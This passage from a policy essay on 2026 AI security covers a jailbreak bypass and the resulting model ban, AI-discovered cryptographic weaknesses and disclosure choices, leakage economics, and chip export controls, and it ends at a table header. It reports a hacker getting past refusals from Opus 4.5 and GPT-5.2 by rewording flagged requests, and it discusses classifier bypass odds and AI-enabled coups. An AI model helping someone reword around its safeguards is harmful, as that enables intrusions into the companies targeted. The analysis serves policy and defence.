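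The clearest security gain is the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring could catch someone who keeps trying. How much the ban contributed to the fix depends on what was said in the disputed conversation with Amodei. The ban probably forced the company to act if he had refused to fix the bypass, but a phone call setting a deadline might have been enough if he was willing.

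The two sides also seem to have had different standards for which bypasses needed stopping. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same point and recommends judging each bypass by how much danger it adds. A government that withdrew models over any bypass at all would have to withdraw every frontier model.

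In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating bypasses from 0 to 4. It considers how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, whatever its other scores. For example, a bypass that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would rate 0 today.

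By Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's bypass would rank at or near the bottom of this scale. That suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale, but the principle is sound because stopping one customer from getting help that a dozen other models offer does little for security. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to make such assessments through a standing process, which would at least give officials a judgement that did not come from the developer.

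### Whether such bans help attackers

Some critics went further and argued that the ban helped attackers, who could keep using open-weight models while defenders obeyed the law. An open-source AI platform, which stands to gain if customers lose confidence in closed models, made this argument in Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models or something almost as good. The open letter also stressed that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Some of its signatories worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, such as Google, a Glasswing partner. Moussouris wrote that losing Fable and Mythos inconvenienced Chinese developers, who had been distilling American models, but did not slow them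 down.

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, made the most detailed case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to focus on securing their systems. He cited an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

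Uren's main example partly undercuts the claim that attackers prefer open models. A hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged a total of only ten violations, and each time the hacker reworded the request and continued. Better access controls might have stopped him, but Uren argues that he could now do the same with an open-weight model running on his own computer.

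The ban helped attackers, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. Defenders still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the ban reduced their lead over attackers without putting them behind. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking, and the ban lasted eighteen days, only about 8% to 15% of that lag. A ban as long as the lag would have been much worse, because attackers could by then have downloaded a comparable model while a law-abiding hospital in Toronto was still waiting for a licence.

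## Keeping discoveries secret: the cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The ban on Mythos and Fable could stop people from using those two models, but no government can block access to a mathematical fact in the same way. Such a finding is harder to guard than a model because someone else may discover it independently.

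### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely before they can talk. Stanford (2026) compares this to having to meet every phone contact in person before calling them. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which each person has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

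RSA, one of the most widely used methods, shows how the keys are linked. The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with another number, 3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7^3 = 343, divides it by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to a secret power, 27, divides by 55 and gets back the remainder 7. The secret power is 27 because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), so anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate it. Splitting 55 is easy, but typical RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer split such a number in a reasonable time.

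Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that such methods don't exist, and that AI might overturn them.

Private keys can also produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. A phone uses these signatures to confirm that an update comes from the manufacturer. Someone who could forge them could install their own software on the phone.

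A mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes, whereas an ordinary software flaw affects one product and its maker can often fix it by changing a few lines of code. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cryptography protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and power grids. All of these could therefore need repair at once. Repairing them means replacing the method, which can mean replacing hardware, and it cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded. Intelligence agencies, including American ones, store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

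Governments had already begun replacing RSA and similar methods because a large enough quantum computer could break them. In 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that should resist quantum computers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish switching to it by 2035. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the most important systems have earlier deadlines, 2030 for the methods that set up keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

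### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic published some of its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, and HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

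Other findings stayed private. VandeHei reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing them since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

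The administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the request would have let tightly defined teams continue some of it in close coordination with the NSA. The request came before rumours about AI and encryption began to spread in late November.

The rumours were at first about a different discovery. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers its research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on one of the papers, posted a hash of its title on November 29. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Nobody can compute the text from the hash, but anyone can hash a guessed title and check whether it matches. By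 the next morning somebody had recovered the title, and Anthropic published its papers that evening.

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately urged everyone who runs, owns or supplies the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's instructions, which include taking inventory of existing encryption, buying quantum-resistant equipment and designing systems so that operators can replace a cryptographic method quickly. The agency prioritized signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, because these signatures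 can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

That week, Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger, HeadTopics reported.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also moved the planned replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

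The companies did not announce a pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report published in Khaleej Times the next day, said the statement appeared to confirm that the companies' encryption tests were continuing. That interpretation is reasonable, but the companies did not say whether they had limited the work as the NSA asked. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied.

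### What the companies found and withheld

The lattice papers are easy to confuse with the weaknesses that worried the government, partly because news of both broke in the same week.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some encryption in use on the internet |
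| Published | Four papers | Only that the weaknesses exist |
| Threat today | None in practice | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the government |
| Effect on post-quantum standards | Less long-term confidence in two of them | None |

The main lattice result is an algorithm for quantum computers that beats earlier methods only on keys much larger than anyone uses. On keys of normal size, it is far slower than existing attacks. The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, a related family of problems with less internal regularity.

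The companies have told the public much less about the other weaknesses. They said these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They have not named the affected cryptographic methods or said how much easier an attack becomes, whether it needs a quantum computer, or whether both companies found the same weakness. Nobody outside a small group can tell whether another country already knows about these weaknesses.

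Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies commonly use, but suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard in elliptic-curve cryptography, an alternative to RSA. These steps might mean that officials worry more about elliptic curves than about long RSA keys. But the NSA had never approved the removed methods for these networks and did not say that anyone had broken them, so it may simply have been enforcing old rules.

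A weakness can be serious without making an attack practical. Suppose the best known attack on a method needs 2^128 steps and a discovery cuts this to 2^100. That is about 268 million times fewer steps, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second discovery cut the number of steps by the same factor, the computer would need about 80 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show how officials could honestly see no immediate threat and still want everyone to hurry.

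### Staying silent or giving a warning

A government that keeps such a weakness secret protects people only until someone else finds it. If it issues a warning, repairs can start, but rivals also learn that there is a weakness to look for.

The argument for silence needs three premises:

1. Someone who learned of the weakness could exploit it before most people had replaced the affected method.
2. No hostile group already knows about it or will soon discover it.
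3. The people who know about it can keep the secret.

The first premise is plausible because replacement is slow. Even the most important federal systems have until 2030 or 2031 to finish. The premise would fail only if turning the weakness into a practical attack took longer than the replacement, and the companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge whether it would.

The second is the weakest, since two companies have already found weaknesses independently. Outsiders also repeated older secret discoveries, though it took them longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented and published it in 1977. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking symmetric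 ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published their own version around 1990. The independent discoveries came about four and 16 years after the secret ones, at a time when only people could look for them.

The third premise has mixed support. Officials and companies kept the findings quiet for months. But a mathematical method may fit on a page, and both companies' security was reportedly no better than SL3, a level not meant to stop leading state hackers. The lattice research was less sensitive, but someone with early knowledge revealed enough for strangers to work out a paper's title.

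A warning makes sense if it speeds up repairs enough to outweigh the help it gives attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving fast, but they know the details. Their haste is therefore better evidence of how seriously informed people take the weaknesses than of how the public will respond to a vague warning. Many organisations lack the staff and money to replace their encryption in six months.

#### How much delay is worth

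The right delay before a public warning depends on what people do during it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each month of finding the weakness independently, and a public warning raises this to 2% by showing that the search is worthwhile. Repairs take 24 months after a warning. If the government warns everyone at once, the chance that the attacker finds the weakness before the repairs are complete is about 38% (1 − 0.98^24). If it waits a year before warning anyone and nobody prepares in that time, the chance rises to about 45% (1 − 0.99^12 × 0.98^24).

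A year of secrecy can help if officials and large software companies use it to quietly prepare the replacements. If their work cuts the public repair to 12 months, the chance falls to about 30%. In this example, the year of secrecy is worthwhile only if it shortens the later repair by at least six months. Permanent secrecy is the worst option, because the attacker has a 70% chance of finding the weakness within ten years.

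These figures are also invented, and they leave out recorded messages. A spy who stores traffic today can read it once the weakness becomes known, so each month of delay exposes another month of messages. This is a strong argument for an early warning about encryption. The argument is weaker for signatures, because a forged signature is useful only while systems still accept the old method.

#### What a vague warning does

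The dilemma is easier to resolve here than for most software flaws. A software patch usually shows attackers which lines of code were faulty, but here the fix is to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever older method is weak. The NSA could therefore tell people what to do without explaining the discovery.

But vagueness also caused problems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. When the lattice papers turned out to pose no practical threat, the mathematician Elliot Glazer accused everyone who had kept them secret of causing unnecessary panic. thezvi replied that critics had wrongly assumed there was nothing else to worry about. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel,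 2026) put more of the blame on the people who speculated before publication.

Rumours can also force a company to reveal more than it wants. On December 4 Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed online that there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can. thezvi called this trolling, and Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. The denial was useful, but if a company denies every false rumour, its silence will eventually confirm a true one.

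### Whether to slow the research

VandeHei reported that the officials feared Chinese theft. That fear is the best argument for a pause, because a discovery cannot be stolen before it is made. CBS News also pointed out that the AI companies had recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so any new code-breaking method they found might be at risk. A Chinese team that stole even an unfinished method could avoid many false starts.

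Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She accepts that people may need time to assess a discovery and repair systems before the details are published, but she treats this as separate from delaying the discovery itself.

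Her argument has two main premises. The first is that nobody can count on confining mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, a pause in California would not slow China's progress, but American defenders would learn less. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point in their joint statement. The second premise is that people come to trust a method when it survives serious attempts to break it, so with fewer attempts everyone would be less sure which methods are safe.

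The lattice papers support the second premise. Without them, engineers would have known less about the relative strengths of structured and unstructured lattices while choosing methods that they may use for decades. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the papers, also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took. A pause would produce no such reports. In a July commentary, Willison (2026) called the middle of the post-quantum transition the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided that it does not break all the alternatives too.

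The first premise is less certain, because it depends on how far behind other laboratories are. If Chinese developers would need another year to make the same discovery, a pause that prevented a theft could protect people for most of that year, but it would achieve almost nothing if they needed only a month. Goldwasser and the companies also have interests in the outcome, since she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the companies want to keep doing research.

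The NSA has an interest too, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that stayed secret could help it read messages it has already collected, so an outsider might distrust its request to confine the research to teams that coordinate with it. Its early public warning is evidence against that suspicion, because foreign governments that replace their encryption become harder to spy on.

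The narrower request that HeadTopics described is easier to reconcile with Goldwasser's view than a full pause would be. It would limit how many people could leak a discovery while letting some researchers keep looking. It would work less well if the teams were too small to test the replacement methods properly or could not consult outside cryptographers.

### Earlier attempts to control research

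#### The NSA and the academics

The US government first had a serious dispute with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman still spoke at a conference that October. He also presented two students' papers for them, because Stanford's lawyer feared the students would be more vulnerable in court. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, but lifted both within months, after public protest.

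Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not forbid publication. One member of the group dissented. He was George Davida, whose own invention had been under one of the secrecy orders.

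The scheme calmed the dispute and gave the NSA an early look at some research, but there is little evidence that it kept important secrets. It had no power over authors who refused to take part, and a single person could defeat it by leaking a paper. In the late 1980s Xerox submitted two encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish them, and the company, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online in 1989.

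The comparison with 2026 is imperfect. Much of the earlier research was about making codes, and publishing it openly helped create the encryption that now protects online shopping and banking. Suppressing it would have left ordinary people with weaker protection. The 2026 findings are about breaking codes, which gives the government a better reason to restrict the details. Voluntary review might also cover more of the important American work today, because only a few companies have the strongest models.

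#### The Corson report

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. It found that the Soviets had obtained a great deal of American technology, but that very little of the damage came from universities and open scientific communication. The panel preferred strict control of a few narrow areas to loose control of many. It proposed limited restrictions on unclassified university research only if four conditions held:

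1. The technology is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
2. It has a direct military use, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that also have it protect it equally well.

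If China replaces the Soviet Union in the panel's conditions, the undisclosed weaknesses probably meet the first and may well meet the third. They fit the second less well, although reading an enemy's messages is plainly a military use. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows what Chinese laboratories have found. A secret that meets all four conditions could fail the fourth within months, so officials would have to keep checking. The panel had no power to make rules, but its findings shaped later policy.

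#### NSDD-189

President Ronald Reagan adopted that policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on September 21, 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, those results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the research rather than informally restrict unclassified papers. The directive gave universities a clear rule that later administrations kept, although disputes continued over contracts and foreign students.

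It offers much less guidance for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for much of their research themselves and often keep the results as trade secrets, so their work does not fit well under a rule about federally funded science that researchers normally publish. Officials also cannot simply classify a private discovery, because outside a few areas such as nuclear weapons, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. This may be why the government asked the laboratories to pause, although it had shown with Mythos and Fable that it was willing to stretch export law when a request failed.

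## How much leakage to accept

Pausing research or withdrawing a model may prevent a leak, but it also causes losses, and beyond some point these exceed the harm the leak would do. One way to find that point is to add the losses from security measures to the expected losses from leaks and look for the level of security with the lowest total.

### A simple calculation

Let p be the chance of a leak and L the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is p × L. Assume that cutting the chance to p costs k × ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm and k reflects how expensive security is. Under this assumption, every halving of the risk costs the same amount. The total is:

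total cost = k × ln(1/p) + p × L

When the risk is p, lowering it slightly costs k/p and saves L per unit of risk removed. The total cost is lowest where these two amounts are equal, at p = k/L. If k is $100 million and L is $10 billion, the best p is 1%.

| Chance of a leak | Security | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230 million | $1,000 million | $1,230 million |
| 1% | $461 million | $100 million | $561 million |
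| 0.1% | $691 million | $10 million | $701 million |
| 0.01% | $921 million | $1 million | $922 million |

Going from 1% to 0.01% costs another $460 million and avoids an expected loss of only $99 million.

Under the formula, zero is never the best choice for a finite L, because ln(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. Zero is best only if the loss is unlimited or the remaining risk can be removed cheaply. A developer already at 1% should pay up to $100 million for a measure that would eliminate the remaining risk. Deleting every copy of the weights is one such measure, and it might cost almost nothing for a model that nobody uses any more.

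Nobody knows L for a real model, and the best p depends heavily on it. With the same k, the best p is 10% if a leak would cost $1 billion and 0.01% if it would cost $1 trillion. People who agree about security may therefore still disagree about how much leakage to accept, because they have different views of what a thief could do with the model.

Underestimating L also costs more than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates the loss tenfold accepts 0.1% leakage instead of 1% and wastes about $140 million. One that underestimates it tenfold accepts 10% and wastes about $670 million. This is a good reason to accept less leakage than the best estimate of L implies, but not to aim for zero. It also supports government involvement, because a company that bears only a tenth of the harm will choose 10% even if it estimates the total harm perfectly.

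### Losses that nobody can undo

Some losses arguably should not go into an average. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base this argument on ruin, an outcome from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and has nothing left to bet. They treat harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They also warn that small risks accumulate: someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined.

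The formula gives the same answer, since k/L falls to zero as L grows without limit. How much leakage to accept therefore depends on which leaks could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. They do not apply it to nuclear energy, for example, because they consider the harm comparatively limited and better understood.

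Most leaks of today's models would not be harmful enough to justify a zero target. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, but its theft may do only limited damage, and a model that is good at hacking loses much of its extra danger once open-weight models catch up. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be a much stronger candidate. The argument therefore supports a zero target for a few assets but is little help in setting targets for the rest.

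Even for those assets, treating a leak as an infinite loss does not settle the decision if withholding the asset could also cause one. Withholding a model might delay a vaccine or let a less careful developer get ahead, and either could conceivably end in catastrophe. If every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, and officials still have to compare probabilities. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, but someone still has to decide which ones.

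A more modest version of the argument does not rely on infinities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses choices between an option with well-understood consequences and one that could bring unpleasant surprises. The safe option is better if its assumed advantage in the unforeseen cases, multiplied by the weight given to those cases, exceeds the other option's weighted advantage in the foreseen ones. If releasing a model looks $2 billion better on everything foreseen, and surprises get a weight of 5%, withholding it is better only if its advantage when a surprise occurs would be more than $40 billion. This makes the disagreement clearer, although both the weight and the $40 billion are still guesses.

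### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula counts only spending on security. A strict policy can also slow research, drive away foreign staff, shut out allies, reduce outside scrutiny and concentrate power.

No published study measures how much security slows frontier research. If it slowed a laboratory by 10%, the laboratory would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, or a fifth of a six-month lead. Stealing a year's insights might save a rival about five months. Judged by time alone, the security would be worthwhile only if it prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a 24% chance of happening that year.

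There is also little evidence on whether strict security drives away talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing number of them are staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An American rule against hiring Chinese citizens would therefore exclude a large share of the best candidates. But those who stay may have found good jobs at home, so the trend does not show that American security drove them away. The June 2026 ban, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models, was too short to settle the question.

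The evidence about allies is better. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the 2025 chip controls spared only 18 countries and restricted friendly ones, such as Iceland, that were not suspected of widespread smuggling. Burga argues that such broad bans weaken American companies and encourage buyers to find other suppliers, who may eventually become serious competitors.

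Countries with something to trade can get better terms. In July 2026 the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips there without a licence, according to *News and Updates* on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website. The Emirates had promised matching investment in American data centres and supported a US military operation. A poorer ally might be just as trustworthy but have less to offer. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview with Tom Reed that by default most countries without their own frontier models will bear the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits.

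Restricting access to models also restricts who can study them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. The secrecy of the White House's review framework adds to the problem.

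### Power in fewer hands

Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that security policy could leave control of AI with a few companies and intelligence agencies, even if nobody is plotting to seize power. Officials ask whether someone could steal, distil or jailbreak a model, and companies can honestly reply only that this is unlikely or would take time. Leicht thinks such answers will not satisfy an intelligence official or a frightened politician, so each question tends to produce another restriction. The government often reverses part of a restriction later, but some of it usually remains.

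Leicht also explains why such control might last. Governments failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because the technology was so hard to locate and restrict. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, scarce chips and heavy investment, all of which a government can influence. Whoever controls the best models could use them to monitor other developers and the chip trade, and so stay ahead.

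Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that company executives or officials could cite security to demand exclusive access to the most capable systems. In the extreme case, one person could command millions of superintelligent systems and use them to seize power. This forecast concerns systems far more capable than today's, but the first step, restricting access for security reasons, has already happened.

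Commercial interests may push in the same direction. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. That is one unnamed person's account, and a company can sincerely fear open models while profiting from a ban.

The best answer to Leicht is that a leak gives power to the thief rather than the public, and the thief may well be a foreign intelligence service with large data centres that is not accountable to American courts or voters. People worried about concentration should therefore want more institutions to have a say over the few most dangerous models, rather than more copies of them. Looser security would also fail to address the main economic cause of concentration. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes much of the trend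 to the rising cost of building AI, which only a few organisations can afford. By the end of 2025, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

This answer is convincing as a defence of guarding the weights, and Leicht could accept most of it. *Locked Down* treats the security risks as real and does not call for leaks or for releasing everything. It proposes dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. Zero leakage is compatible with this division, because a government can authorise more overseers. Most of them would need reports and supervised tests rather than copies of the weights, so they would add fairly little risk. The answer is much weaker as a defence of current policy, in which the NSA decides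 which models need review and the rules are secret.

### Whether leaky controls still work

American controls on AI chips have leaked for years, so they are a useful test of whether an imperfect policy is worth having. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which measured the chips by the electricity they use.

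| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.5 million newer chips | Not given |

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by their likely sales. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both rely on guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, which accounts for much of the wide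 range in its estimates.

In a separate check using customs records, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

The US has kept a large lead in computing despite the smuggling, though leaks shrink that lead considerably. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, or only about seven times as much. With no exports and no smuggling in 2026, the US would gain 31 times as much computing power as China, according to a researcher at the Institute for Progress quoted in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500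 mdd* (2026).

The controls are only one reason for the American lead in computing. American AI companies also have far more money to spend on chips, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in computing, with the best Chinese models only about six months behind.

Controls can also help a rival's own industry. When official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Institute for Progress argues that China would favour its own chips even without controls and cannot make enough of them. The evidence so far supports the second point, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

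US policy on chips does not aim for zero leakage. In January 2026, the US stopped refusing by default to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, and began reviewing applications case by case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

A leaky control works much better for chips than for weights. If a chip control stops 90% of shipments, the rival gets a tenth of the computing power it wanted. If a developer's defences stop 90% of attempts to steal its weights and thieves make ten independent attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and one success is enough to take the whole model. The record on chips is therefore good evidence for tolerating leaks of things a rival needs in bulk, but poor evidence for tolerating leaks of weights or methods.

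### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Chinese companies also gained access to restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting time on chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply about 1.1 million rented H100-equivalents, more than the central estimate for smuggling.

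A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this trade. Exporters and foreign data centres need a licence if a data centre provides Chinese companies with computing power above a limit of roughly 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips or more. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier sends the export office monthly reports. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as an online shop's suggested products, is exempt if the exporter reports it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

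Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the rule does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Northern Virginia. He also expects smugglers to move to countries the rule does not name.

The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the export office previously said its rules did not cover providing computing power, and that the office supported a bill to give it this authority, which Congress has not passed. The office now maintains that some of this trade has been illegal since 2023 (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026), but a court might disagree.

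Reports of the expected effect come mostly from unnamed people. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, says Moonshot fears that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American developers had made distillation harder, and the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind leading Western ones, could fall about nine months behind.

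These are forecasts made within weeks of the rule. Existing data centres have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, and companies are already adapting. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and has begun distilling Google and Meta models instead of OpenAI and Anthropic ones.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the controls to widen the American lead at first but eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the rule will have delayed China's AI industry but given up some future American influence over it.

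### Four policies

A government could aim for zero leakage of everything, aim for zero on a short list of assets, delay access until defenders have repaired their systems, or allow wide access and spend more on defence.

| Policy | Chance of keeping the asset secret | Cost to research and users | Effect on power | Protection after a leak |
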